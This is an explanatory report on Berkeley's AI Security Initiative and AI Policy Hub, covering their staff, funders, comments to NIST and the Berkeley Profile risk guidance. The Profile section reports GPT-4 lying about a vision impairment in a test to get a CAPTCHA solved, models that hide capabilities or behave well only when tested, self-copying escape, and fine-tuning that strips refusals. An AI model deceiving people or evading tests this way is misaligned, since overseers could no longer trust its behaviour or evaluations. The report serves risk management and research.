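# UC Berkeley's AI Security Initiative and AI Policy Hub

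## What are the AI Security Initiative and the AI Policy Hub, and who runs them?

The AI Security Initiative is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Its staff write guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence, mainly for the companies that build the most capable models, and take part in several bodies that draft AI standards. The AI Policy Hub is a fellowship programme for Berkeley graduate students that the Initiative started in 2022 with another Berkeley group, the CITRIS Policy Lab. Neither has regulatory power, so developers and government agencies can choose whether to use what they publish.

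### The centre, the Initiative and the CITRIS Policy Lab

The Initiative is part of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) in Berkeley's School of Information. A gift from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation established CLTC in November 2014, according to the centre's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report*. AI is only one of the centre's subjects. CLTC helped start cybersecurity clinics, in which students give free security help to non-profits and city governments, and in 2023 it ran workshops in Kigali, Delhi, Singapore and elsewhere on what digital security might look like in 2030.

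CLTC launched the Initiative in 2019, according to UC Berkeley's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*, the early 2026 advertisement for the director's job. The university lists the Initiative's work as research on how to anticipate and measure AI risks; guidance for developers, users and policymakers; workshops that bring together people from different sectors; and work inside standards and governance bodies. The director is expected to spend a quarter of their time running the programme, a quarter on their own research, a fifth raising money from foundations and donors, and a tenth on outside bodies, such as the AI consortium of the US standards agency NIST.

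The Initiative's emphasis seems to have shifted over the years. Digital Watch's directory entry *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* describes it as studying global security issues such as automated cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. The 2026 advertisement puts risk management first, which better fits the group's publications since 2023.

The workshops inform the publications. The researchers drew on a roundtable in Berkeley in November 2024 and an online workshop a month later for *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on setting limits beyond which a model should not go ahead. People from universities, companies, civil society and government took part, though the researchers note that participants do not necessarily endorse the recommendations.

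CITRIS (Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society), the Hub's other parent, is a University of California institute spanning four campuses: Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz. Brandie Nonnecke founded its Policy Lab, and CITRIS now runs this work under the name CITRIS Tech Policy. Besides working together on the fellowship, the Lab and the Initiative interviewed Washington state employees about their use of generative AI, to help the state's technology agency write its own guidelines. Nonnecke also co-wrote the Berkeley Profile, the Initiative's main guidance document for developers of general-purpose AI models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks).

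### The people

Jessica Newman led the Initiative for most of its existence. She studied anthropology at Berkeley and public policy at Harvard, and had worked as an AI policy specialist for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that later funded the Hub. *Jessica Newman*, a biography from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, still lists her as director of the Initiative and co-director of the Hub, as does Tech Policy Press's *Jessica Newman*.

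Both biographies are undated and probably out of date. UC Berkeley was looking for a new director in early 2026, with a first review of applications on 17 March. Nada Madkour now uses the title Director of the AI Security Initiative in *Nada Madkour*, her profile on the publishing platform Substack. She has a doctorate in cybersecurity and was previously the group's senior AI standards development researcher. She still had that title in February 2026, according to Bay Area Science's event listing *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*. She probably took over from Newman some time after that event and runs the Initiative in late 2026.

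Anthony Barrett led the team that wrote the Berkeley Profile. *Anthony M. Barrett*, on Tech Policy Press, describes him as a visiting scholar based in Washington, D.C., who works on AI standards and on events with very high or catastrophic consequences. He has held other posts alongside that one. In his forum profile, *Tony Barrett*, he lists himself as senior policy analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university research, and as co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

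Three more researchers appear on most of the group's recent guidance. Deepika Raman is a non-resident research fellow who came from MIT's computer science laboratory and India's Ministry of Electronics and IT, according to Tech Policy Press' *Deepika Raman*. She presented the Agentic Profile, the group's 2026 guidance on AI agents, at its launch. Evan R. Murphy co-wrote that document and the Berkeley Profile, which lists him as affiliated with the Initiative. Krystal Jackson also worked on both documents but has since left, and is now director for AI security at the Institute for Security and Technology, according to the institute's *Krystal Jackson*. Before Berkeley, she worked at the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies.

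Nonnecke has left as well. She is now senior policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose page *Brandie Nonnecke* lists her CITRIS post as a former one. As of late 2026, neither of the Hub's former co-directors appears to hold the Berkeley job from which she ran it.

### Newman's own research

Newman's individual work is mostly about what happens after a government or company announces good intentions for AI. One strand compares national AI strategies and policies, which CNAS describes as her focus. CNAS lists among her publications *Toward AI Security: Global Aspirations for a More Resilient Future* and *AI Principles in Context: Tensions and Opportunities for the United States and China*.

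A second strand of research covers practices inside organisations. Newman begins *Decision Points in AI Governance* by observing that dozens of groups had published "AI principles" since 2016, but few people had studied how institutions apply them (the 2020 blog post *Operationalising AI ethics* reprints her summary). She examined three attempts to apply such principles: Microsoft's AI ethics committee, OpenAI's decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages, and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

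The study found that Microsoft's ethics committee had helped write the company's internal policy on contracts with the US Department of Defense. In the OECD case, the G20 countries would not have later adopted AI principles without Japan's leadership, as VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice* reported when the study came out in May 2020. In both cases, a principle had an effect because a particular body or government pushed for it when a decision was being made. Three cases can show how this happens but not how often, and Newman picked organisations that were already making an effort.

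Her 2023 paper, *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, is more of a tool than a study. NIST had just released its AI Risk Management Framework, known as the AI RMF, in which it set out seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) these are:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it was built for, and keeps doing it
- safe: it does not endanger life, health or property
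- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- accountable and transparent: outsiders can get information about it, and somebody answers for it
- explainable and interpretable: users can learn how it reached a result and what the result means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information
- fair: its makers look for harmful bias and keep it in check

An engineer who reads "secure and resilient" doesn't learn from it what to check on a given day. Newman broke the characteristics down into 150 more specific properties and sorted them by the stage of a system's life at which they matter, beginning with planning and design. Each property comes with one or more questions for the team to consider and with pointers to the relevant parts of the AI RMF. She also marked the properties that concern systems which deal directly with people. (*AI Trustworthiness Property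 Library*, an unofficial database version, keeps this structure.)

Newman spent about a year on the taxonomy. She worked from existing papers and policy documents, interviewed experts, and tested the draft at a CLTC workshop in July 2022, according to the trade newsletter Knowledgespeak. That method is good for finding out what specialists think a team should consider, but it doesn't test whether teams that work through the questions end up with safer systems.

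NIST later included the taxonomy in its online resource centre for AI RMF users, as one of a small number of outside documents. The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity says several companies and government agencies have built the taxonomy into their AI governance, but doesn't name them.

### The AI Policy Hub

CITRIS and CLTC launched the Hub in March 2022 and took in six graduate students that year, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*. Two more groups of six followed, in 2023–24 and 2024–25. Each fellow spent an academic year on their own research project, which had to address a policy question. Fellows received mentoring from faculty and staff, training sessions, introductions to policymakers and a slot at a public symposium at the end of the year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley* (2023). Eleven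 Berkeley professors served as advisers over the three years.

The programme was open to any discipline, but five of the six fellows in the second cohort were doctoral students in electrical engineering and computer sciences. The sixth came from the School of Information (CITRIS, *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows*). The third cohort was more mixed, with three fellows from electrical engineering and computer sciences and one each from public policy, law and social welfare.

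CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub* briefly describes what the third cohort presented in April 2025. Syomantak Chaudhuri worked on differential privacy, a way to compute something from many people's data while revealing very little about any one of them, usually by adding random noise to the result. If two datasets differ only in one person's record, the probability of getting a result in any given set from one dataset may be at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other. With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by about 10 percent, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether that person's record was included. With ε = 1, they can differ by a factor of 2.7. A smaller ε means more noise and a less accurate result, and normally whoever holds the data picks a single ε for everybody. Chaudhuri asked whether users could set their own privacy thresholds instead, and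 reported at the symposium that they could, without making the model unreliable. For lawmakers, this would make individual choice over privacy a technical option as well as a legal one.

Jaiden Fairoze studied cryptographic ways to verify provenance, or where an AI system came from. The basic tool is the digital signature. The maker attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Anyone can copy or remove a plain text label. A rule requiring AI developers to identify their products is much easier to enforce if the identification is hard to fake.

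A related project in the second cohort aimed to develop publicly verifiable proofs that an AI system is fair, valid and reliable. At present, an outsider who wants to know whether a company's claim about its model is true mostly has to trust the company or get access to the model. A proof that anyone can check would make both unnecessary.

Mengyu Han, a master's student in public policy, asked where reports of AI incidents should come from if governments want to base rules on harm that has occurred. A collection built from press coverage leaves out harms that reporters miss, so the choice of source affects which harms look common. In the rest of the third cohort, Audrey Mitchell, a law student, examined safeguards for the use of AI in legal proceedings, Ezinne Nwankwo wrote guidance for social services that use data-driven tools, and Laura Pathak looked at how developers can consult the people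 their systems affect.

It is harder to establish whether any of this made it into law. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* says the fellows "helped to embed technical defense into national policy", but does not identify the policy.

That article, from March 2026, is a retrospective on three cohorts and 18 fellows, and the Hub has probably stopped taking new fellows. CITRIS announced each earlier cohort, but its policy news from January 2025 to October 2026, collected in *Policy*, includes no call for Hub applications and no fourth cohort. It doesn't include a notice of closure either. In October 2026, CITRIS advertised a different programme, the Responsible Tech Fellowship, for undergraduates and graduates on all four campuses. An earlier round of that fellowship placed students in government internships.

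### Who pays

The Hub's main known funder was the Future of Life Institute, which lists a $600,000 grant for it. The institute campaigns to keep powerful technologies, especially AI, from causing catastrophic harm. It is best known for its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

The standards work has also received funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the acknowledgments in version 1.1 of the Berkeley Profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a large grantmaker that tries to find the causes where money does the most good, and counts potential risks from advanced AI among them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports organisations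 that work on humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety as a core focus. It has organised about $152 million in gifts and grants, according to Granted AI's *Survival and Flourishing Fund AI Safety Grant*.

Open Philanthropy paired each small grant to CLTC with a larger one for related work at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit where Barrett also had a post. In July 2021, the grants were $25,000 for CLTC (Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2021)) and $300,000 for the non-profit (Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*). In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended another $20,000 for CLTC and $210,000 for the non-profit. The largest pair came in 2024, with $200,000 for CLTC (Open Philanthropy's *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity AI Risk Management Frameworks 2024* (2024)) and $713,000 for the non-profit (Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential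 Risk Initiative AI Risk Management Frameworks 2024* (2024)). The grants total $245,000 for CLTC and a little over $1.2 million for the non-profit, so CLTC's grants were a small share of what Open Philanthropy spent on this kind of work.

The group also had a grant from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, for the research on risk thresholds.

### NIST, the AI RMF and soft law

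Most of what the Initiative publishes is written to fit into documents by others, especially the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidance, but it does not regulate AI companies. It is now revising its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023.

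The AI RMF divides the work of managing AI risk into four "functions". Suppose a company wants to offer clinics a chatbot that answers patients' questions:

- **Govern** covers policies, roles and responsibilities. The company decides, before launch, which employee has the authority to take the chatbot offline.
- **Map** is the identification of risks in context. Staff write down who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong, for instance that someone with chest pain asks it for advice at night.
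- **Measure** is testing and rating. Testers send the chatbot several hundred messages of that sort and count how often it fails to tell the patient to call an ambulance.
- **Manage** is the decision about what to do. The company looks at the failure rate and delays the launch, adds a nurse who reads urgent messages, or accepts the risk and records why.

Each function has numbered categories and subcategories. Under Map 1.5, for example, an organisation determines and documents how much risk it will tolerate. The Berkeley researchers use the same numbers in their guidance, so a company that already follows the AI RMF can see where each piece of advice belongs.

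The AI RMF is general because it is meant for every kind of AI, from spam filters to frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available). A profile adapts it to one kind of technology or use. For example, Manage 2.4 is about having a way to shut down a system that misbehaves. A company can easily do this with a chatbot on its own servers. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot switch off the copies that other people have downloaded, as Barrett and colleagues point out. A profile for general-purpose models therefore has to cover what developers do about shutdown before release. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. Outside groups can also write profiles, including the Berkeley Profile.

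Barrett and colleagues also wrote their guidance to work with ISO/IEC 23894, the international counterpart to the AI RMF. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in February 2023. Like the AI RMF, it offers general, voluntary guidance on managing AI risk. In a keynote for a 2026 standards summit, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards yet existed for AI agents.

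Documents like these are often called soft law. They are not legally binding, but courts, insurers or regulators may come to treat them as the expected standard. Pozza (2020), in *Soft Law Approaches to Trust, Accountability, and Security in AI Applications*, describes how companies and governments had been writing broad AI principles and then looking for ways to apply them. If a chatbot's bad advice injures a patient and the patient sues for negligence, the court has to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the patient's lawyer could well cite a well-known risk framework. An insurer might ask about the same framework before agreeing to cover the company. However, a judge can find a voluntary document irrelevant, and an insurer may never have heard of it.

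## What did the Berkeley researchers ask of NIST and the EU, and what was adopted?

Berkeley researchers wrote to NIST at least five times between September 2021 and February 2024. Four of the letters were about the AI RMF, which NIST was then drafting, and the fifth was about an executive order on AI. They mainly wanted the framework to cover harm to society at large, including catastrophes, and to include guidance for companies on how to address it. NIST cites one of their papers, and some of its later wording matches their requests, but NIST did not copy the detailed guidance on catastrophic risk that they had drafted for it. The clearest borrowing involving the EU was by the researchers, who built ideas from the draft EU AI Act into their own guidance.

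### The first requests

NIST began in 2021 with a request for information, a public call for comments. Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, asked the agency to spell out what it meant by risks to society. They proposed three groups:

- risks to democracy and security, such as disinformation that sways an election
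- risks to human rights and well-being, including inequity, environmental damage and threats to public health
- global catastrophic risks, in which an accident, misuse or an unintended effect of AI harms very large numbers of people

They also asked for guidance on uses that a system's developers didn't plan. A company that assesses only the intended use of a language model will miss most of what people do with it. For the same reason, they wanted NIST to consider treating generality, or how many different tasks a system can be adapted to, as a factor in whether it deserves trust. Assessing generality would ideally be quick and cheap for the many narrow systems, while developers of highly general ones would examine more uses, in more depth and over a longer period.

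Companies have some selfish reasons to care about risks to society, such as their reputation, but in the same response the researchers saw "substantial challenges" in dealing with those risks through a voluntary framework. They suggested combining the framework with standards, structured audits and, in high-risk settings, certification before deployment. NIST kept the framework voluntary.

In January 2022 the researchers commented on NIST's concept paper, an early outline of the framework. Their next letter built on those comments, according to CITRIS Policy Lab's *National AI Guidance*. They wanted NIST to keep the concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk, which called for managing the combined risk from unlikely but very damaging effects and for ensuring the "alignment" of ever more powerful systems, meaning that the systems behave as their designers intend.

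The first full draft had no clear equivalent of that passage. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (April 2022) asked NIST to restore it and said the draft did not sufficiently cover AI risks, especially those to society. Their best argument was that NIST's guide to assessing information security risks, SP 800-30, already has a rating for events with a "catastrophic adverse effect". They were asking NIST to apply to AI an idea it had used in cybersecurity for a decade.

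The Berkeley researchers had three main complaints about the rest of the draft. NIST left it to companies, industries and regulators to decide how much risk is too much but gave no examples, and the researchers suggested taking some from the draft EU AI Act. NIST also wrote of a system's "use" and "purpose" in the singular, which doesn't fit a model with thousands of uses. Finally, it divided the characteristics of trustworthy AI into technical and socio-technical ones, which the researchers thought might be unhelpful. Security counted as technical, for example, but a person still has to choose how to measure it and what result is good enough.

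### The 2022 paper

The researchers assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risk in time for version 1.0 of its framework. NIST had also indicated that companies needed guidance they could act on, not just high-level principles. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) therefore offered draft passages that NIST could insert into the framework. The researchers revised these passages in February 2023, after version 1.0 had come out.

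The researchers set criteria for what to include. Each passage had to be clear, affordable to follow, and compatible with existing standards and the way businesses already manage risk. It had to be small and separable, so that NIST could accept one passage and reject another. An auditor had to be able to check whether a company had followed it. If nobody could yet measure a risk, the company should at least document the steps it took. The text also had to remain usable for about ten years, the researchers' guess at how long NIST would take between updates. NIST was revising the framework in less than four years. The researchers left topics that failed these tests for later versions.

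Four areas passed:

- **Unintended uses and misuses.** The company lists other uses of its system and ways to misuse it, and returns to the list at least once a year. For each misuse, staff note whether the attacker is targeting the system or using it against somebody else. Marketing and sales staff help to think of uses, and security staff help to think of misuses.
- **Catastrophic risk.** Staff look for scenarios with severe consequences for society. They don't drop one because it is unlikely, or because they can't yet estimate its probability.
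- **Human rights.** The company goes through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and asks how its system could affect each right. Under Article 12, on privacy, it would ask whether someone could use the system for surveillance.
- **Reporting.** By the time of deployment, the company tells users and others about the risk factors it found, without details that would help an attacker. It reports incidents when they happen.

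The second area comes with a five-level scale, adapted from SP 800-30, for rating how bad an event would be. A "low" event causes minor harm or minor financial loss. A "moderate" one causes significant harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries. A "high" one has a severe or catastrophic effect, such as loss of life or major financial loss, and a "very high" one has several such effects.

The researchers kept nearly all of this wording, but changed "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and added a list of factors that could lead to catastrophe, including correlated failure. Suppose a hundred hospitals use the same model to sort emergency patients, and an update makes it misjudge certain symptoms. One hospital could send patients to its neighbours while it fixed the problem, but not if all hundred failed at once. A hospital that rates only its own risk would not see this, but the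 model's developer could.

Other factors on the list are bias that affects a large part of the population in the same way, and badly chosen goals. The paper's example of badly chosen goals is social media algorithms that learn to maximise engagement by recommending extremist content. The list also includes the potential for many high-impact uses beyond the original one, as with general-purpose models, and the ability to speed up the improvement of AI itself.

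Nearly every frontier model would count as a general-purpose system with many high-impact uses. The list is therefore useful for distinguishing frontier models from systems like spam filters, but less useful to a developer judging which of two frontier models is more dangerous.

The paper also recommended that NIST write a profile for general-purpose AI. Barrett and colleagues divided AI systems into a few large general-purpose models, the applications that others build on them, and the many small systems made for one task. The profile would mainly address the developers of the large models, so makers of single-task systems would have no extra costs. The researchers published the Berkeley Profile in November 2023 without waiting for NIST.

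### The second draft and the executive order

NIST published its second draft in 2022 with the first version of the Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions and reading for each subcategory of the AI RMF. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (28 September 2022) was much more favourable than the researchers' April letter. The researchers praised many improvements and urged NIST to keep a new passage on the most dangerous systems. The passage advised that if severe harm was already occurring or catastrophic risks were present, organisations should stop development and deployment until they could sufficiently reduce the risk.

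They objected to one change between the drafts. The first asked companies to plan a response to every risk they listed, but the second asked for this only for "the most significant risks". The researchers argued that some smaller risks are cheap to fix, and that a company may accept a risk but should decide to do so rather than ignore all but the most significant ones.

The researchers suggested that NIST list the 2022 paper as a reference in more places in the Playbook, including Map 1.1, on a system's context and uses, and Map 5.1, on its impacts. As a larger step, they suggested copying or adapting several pages of the paper, which they attached. They also wanted the Playbook to include a question about what perverse behaviour a system's objective might encourage, and to mention the magnitude of an impact wherever it mentioned the likelihood. A company that looks only at likelihood could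 overlook a rare disaster.

The last of the five letters concerns Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which gave NIST several new tasks, including writing a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. In *Response to NIST Request for Information*, Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke (2024) offered the Berkeley Profile as a resource and made three further points.

The first request was that developers start by restricting access to a model, because publishing its weights is irreversible and makes its safeguards easier to remove. Developers should publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period, but the researchers did not say how long that is. They accepted that openness has benefits, but thought developers could provide many of them by other means, such as publishing the weights of smaller models.

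They also asked for standards for the developers of the underlying models, who are often better able to handle unexpected abilities than the companies that build applications on them. They told NIST that watermarks and labels would do little about sexual deepfakes. They wanted platforms to remove the images quickly and governments to criminalize creating and intentionally spreading them, which NIST cannot do.

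### What NIST took up

The best evidence of influence is a citation in NIST's current Playbook, which lists the 2022 paper under Map 5.1 as one of five references on the likelihood and magnitude of impacts. NIST had already listed the paper under the same topic in the draft, where it was numbered 5.2. The researchers thanked NIST for that listing in their September letter, so the citation came before their request for more. NIST did not add the paper under Map 1.1, although the researchers had put a note at the front of it for readers coming from either section.

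A reference is a modest form of adoption, because NIST (2022) invited anyone to suggest material for the Playbook and the reference lists are long. The Playbook's own suggestions call for some scale for rating impacts, perhaps just red, amber and green, but a company has to follow the link to find the scale with its catastrophe factors.

For the other requests, the test is to compare them with what NIST wrote afterwards:

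| Request | Date | NIST's later text |
|---|---|---|
| Treat generality as a factor in trustworthiness | September 2021 | It is not among the seven characteristics in AI RMF 1.0 |
| Drop the division into technical and socio-technical characteristics | April 2022 | NIST dropped it in the second draft |
| Make clear where environmental harm belongs | April 2022 | The second draft has it as an example of "harm to a system" |
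| Write of "uses" and "purposes" in the plural | April 2022 | Map 1.1 in AI RMF 1.0 has both plurals |
| Ask companies to look for other beneficial uses | September 2022 | Map 1.1 includes "potentially beneficial uses" |
| Ask companies to list cases of misuse | September 2022 | The Playbook's Map pages warn of misuse, but give no procedure for listing cases |
| Put "magnitude" beside "likelihood" in three places | September 2022 | The Playbook has it in one of the three |
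| Plan responses to all identified risks | September 2022 | Manage 1.3 covers risks "deemed high priority" |
| Ask what perverse behaviour an objective could encourage | September 2022 | The question is not among the actions for Map 1.1 |

NIST seems to have been more willing to change its terms than to add work for companies. Changes that matched Berkeley's requests don't prove that NIST was following Berkeley, because when many organisations comment on the same text, several can point to the same change. ITI, a trade association of technology companies, also wrote that NIST had incorporated some of ITI's earlier feedback into the second draft.

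AI RMF 1.0 kept the advice to stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, but it gave no method for managing those risks. When Barrett and colleagues revised their paper a month after the framework's release, they wrote that NIST had so far treated such risks more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance.

The evidence of influence is weaker for NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024. In their 2022 paper, the researchers had asked for a profile of general-purpose AI, which is a closely related subject. But NIST wrote its profile under the executive order, which is enough to explain why it exists. The researchers could have influenced its content through the February letter and their comments to NIST's public working group on generative AI, but the overlap in subject alone doesn't show that they did.

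### The European Union

The researchers used the draft EU AI Act as a source from the beginning. Their 2022 paper's advice on misuse draws on the draft's idea of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They suggested that companies sort the possible uses of a system by the draft's risk levels, from unacceptable to minimal. They also wrote their reporting guidance to fit the draft's rules on telling users about remaining risks.

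The Berkeley researchers were less happy with the EU AI Act's focus on particular industries and end uses. In their 2024 letter to NIST, they warned that rules of this kind could leave out the developers of the underlying models. The final Act does cover these developers. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. These duties are close to what the researchers wanted, but they probably didn't result from the researchers' work, because EU governments had already put general-purpose AI into a compromise text that the 2022 paper cites.

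The group addressed a policy brief to both US and EU policymakers in 2023, and later mapped the Berkeley Profile to Articles 53 and 55. The mapping shows companies which parts of the Profile bear on which legal duty, and may help them avoid doing the same work twice. But the group made the mapping itself, so it is not evidence that EU policymakers relied on the Profile. Any resemblance between the Profile and the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code of July 2025 for providers of general-purpose AI models, is not enough to show influence either. That would require a citation or a record of the researchers' part in the drafting.

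### The framework in 2026

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The AI RMF doesn't depend on the order, because Congress had already told NIST to develop the framework before the order was issued. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In 2021 the Berkeley researchers had asked NIST to include risks to society such as disinformation and environmental damage, so the next version may well be further from their requests than the first.

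NIST is now updating AI RMF 1.0 and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. The Playbook's reference to the 2022 paper remains until then.

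## What does the Berkeley Profile tell AI developers to do?

A developer that follows the Berkeley Profile takes nine steps, from listing the ways people could misuse its model to deciding whether to go ahead with it. The researchers regard these steps as the minimum. The Profile describes the steps in some detail but mostly leaves the developer to decide what result is good enough. It is voluntary, but soon after publishing it, the researchers argued that governments should make standards like it compulsory.

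### Who it is for and how the researchers wrote it

Barrett and colleagues wrote the Profile mainly for the few companies that develop the largest general-purpose models, as their 2022 paper had proposed. They also meant it to cover smaller developers, open-weights projects, and models that a company uses only internally, because anyone with access to a model can misuse it. Companies that build applications on someone else's model need only parts of the guidance, and generally not the most expensive parts.

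Most of the document is four long tables, one for each function of the AI RMF. Each row has a subcategory from NIST's framework, the Berkeley advice on it and a list of further reading. The researchers also copied in the passages of NIST's Playbook and Generative AI Profile that they thought most useful for large models. For some subcategories, such as the one on a system's business value, they had nothing to add. They use "should" for a recommendation and "can" for something that is merely possible.

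The researchers based their advice on research papers, their own judgement and what companies were already doing. OpenAI, for example, had listed categories of misuse when it announced GPT-2 in 2019. The researchers also held workshops and interviews and put two full drafts online for comment. Barrett said in the talk *Future Proof?* (2023) that more than 70 people had contributed by October 2023. Two months later, Barrett, Newman and colleagues put the number at more than 100 in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (2023). Some of the feedback came from organisations that develop large models.

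### The nine steps

The labels in brackets are the AI RMF subcategories under which the advice appears.

1. **Go/no-go decisions (Manage 1.1).** Before each major stage or investment, such as a large training run or a release, the developer goes back over the other eight steps and decides whether to continue. It keeps a record of the options and the reasons for its choice.
2. **Responsibility (Govern 2.1).** Each company takes on the tasks for which it has the necessary information or ability, or much more of it than others have. The developer of a model runs the tests that require its training data and passes on the results. Companies that build on the model assess the risks in their own setting and report serious flaws back. The developer needs a written division of tasks, and the researchers suggest keeping the research team, the risk team and the internal auditors separate.
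3. **Risk limits (Map 1.5).** The developer writes a policy on which risks would make it stop developing or deploying a model. For frontier models, the researchers suggest a margin of safety between the limit and the worst plausible failure, as is common in engineering.
4. **Uses and misuses (Map 1.1).** The developer lists the foreseeable uses and misuses of the model, including ones it never intended, and their effects on individuals, groups and society.
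5. **Catastrophic impacts (Map 5.1).** The developer rates how bad each impact could be, using the scale from the 2022 paper or a similar one. The researchers also suggest estimating the number of deaths, since one disaster can be many times worse than another with the same rating.
6. **Red-teaming (Measure 1.1).** Testers look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses before fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, and again in the final version. The developer should have test results from people who are sufficiently independent of the team that built the model. As a guide to effort, the researchers quote Anthropic's figure of more than 100 hours of expert work in each subject.
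7. **Risks that are hard to measure (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).** The developer keeps these in a risk register, describes them in words if it has no numbers, and returns to them later.
8. **Controls (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).** The developer plans safeguards for the whole life of the model, from the choice of training data to emergency shutdown. It increases the computing power for training by no more than about three times at once, and tests the model after each increase. To reach 100 times the original amount, it would need at least five increases, because four would multiply it by only 81.
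9. **Reporting (Govern 4.2).** The developer publishes a model card or system card, a document that describes the model, its limits and its risks. It can leave out sensitive details, especially if auditors can see them.

### What could make the harm severe

For the rating of catastrophic impacts, Barrett and colleagues give developers six main factors to look for, some of them from the 2022 paper:

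- bias that affects many people in the same way
- damage to trust in society or to democratic processes
- failures that happen in many important places at once
- misuse with a high impact, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- an ability to manipulate or deceive people in harmful ways
- loss of understanding and control, for example if a model escapes from a test environment and copies itself to another computer

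The Profile's example of deception comes from pre-release tests of GPT-4. The testers wanted the model to get an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers had given it goals such as gaining power, but had not told it to lie. The episode shows that the model could deceive someone in an artificial test, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

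The detailed guidance adds more factors, such as job losses and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. A model with this ability could undermine red-teaming by behaving well only during the test or by hiding what it can do.

The impact is likely to be greater if several factors apply, particularly if they make each other worse. The researchers don't explain how to combine the factors into one rating, but they say they may add a scoring system in a future version.

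### Publishing a model's weights

Because a developer can't recall published weights, Barrett and colleagues recommend the same staged release as in their 2024 letter to NIST. The developer first offers the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off access. It publishes the weights only after a period without substantial harm, and only if it is confident enough in how it manages the remaining risks. The most capable models should go through the longest and deepest testing.

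The Berkeley Profile is not entirely clear about which models should have a staged release. Its introduction recommends one to anyone who plans to publish the weights of a general-purpose model, while its guidance under Manage 2.4 recommends one for models at or near the frontier. The Profile adds that developers can compare their model with other open-weights models to work out where the frontier is, so a model well behind the best closed ones could still count as a frontier model.

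The researchers see "great value" in openness. More people can use an open model, and more people can examine it and find its flaws, which can make it safer for its users. As substitutes, they suggest access for outside testers and the smaller open models they mentioned to NIST. These seem more convincing for testing than for use. A hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building by running a model on its own computers needs the weights, and a smaller model may not be good enough.

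Staged release also has a weakness, because users usually can't freely retrain a model to remove its safeguards while it is on the developer's servers. A few months without problems are therefore weak evidence of what will happen when they can. The Profile addresses part of this problem under red-teaming, where it recommends testing whether a future open model's safeguards survive further training. The researchers mention that xAI offered its Grok-1 model in stages before publishing the weights, but say they don't know what safety tests the company ran.

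### An invented example

Tarn is an invented company with 80 employees. It has trained a language model that is among the three best open-weights models, though well behind the best closed ones. It wants to publish the weights next month.

Tarn's size doesn't exempt it. Only Tarn has the training data, so it has to run the tests that need that data. It can share its results with other developers, but it can't force them to test their own modified versions.

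The staff list intended uses, such as tutoring and programming, and then misuses, including fraudulent emails, malicious code and help with growing a dangerous virus. They give the virus the highest rating for impact. Under the guidance, Tarn has to consider this risk even if it thinks of its product as a tutor, but it has to set its own limit on how much help a model may give. It decides not to publish any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon.

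Outside biologists then spend 120 hours testing the model. It refuses 97 of their 100 dangerous requests. After they retrain it for a day, it refuses only 11. The 97 refusals would be reassuring if Tarn were going to keep the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights could repeat the retraining. Most of the 89 answers contain only textbook material, but the biologists disagree about whether six of them would really help a novice.

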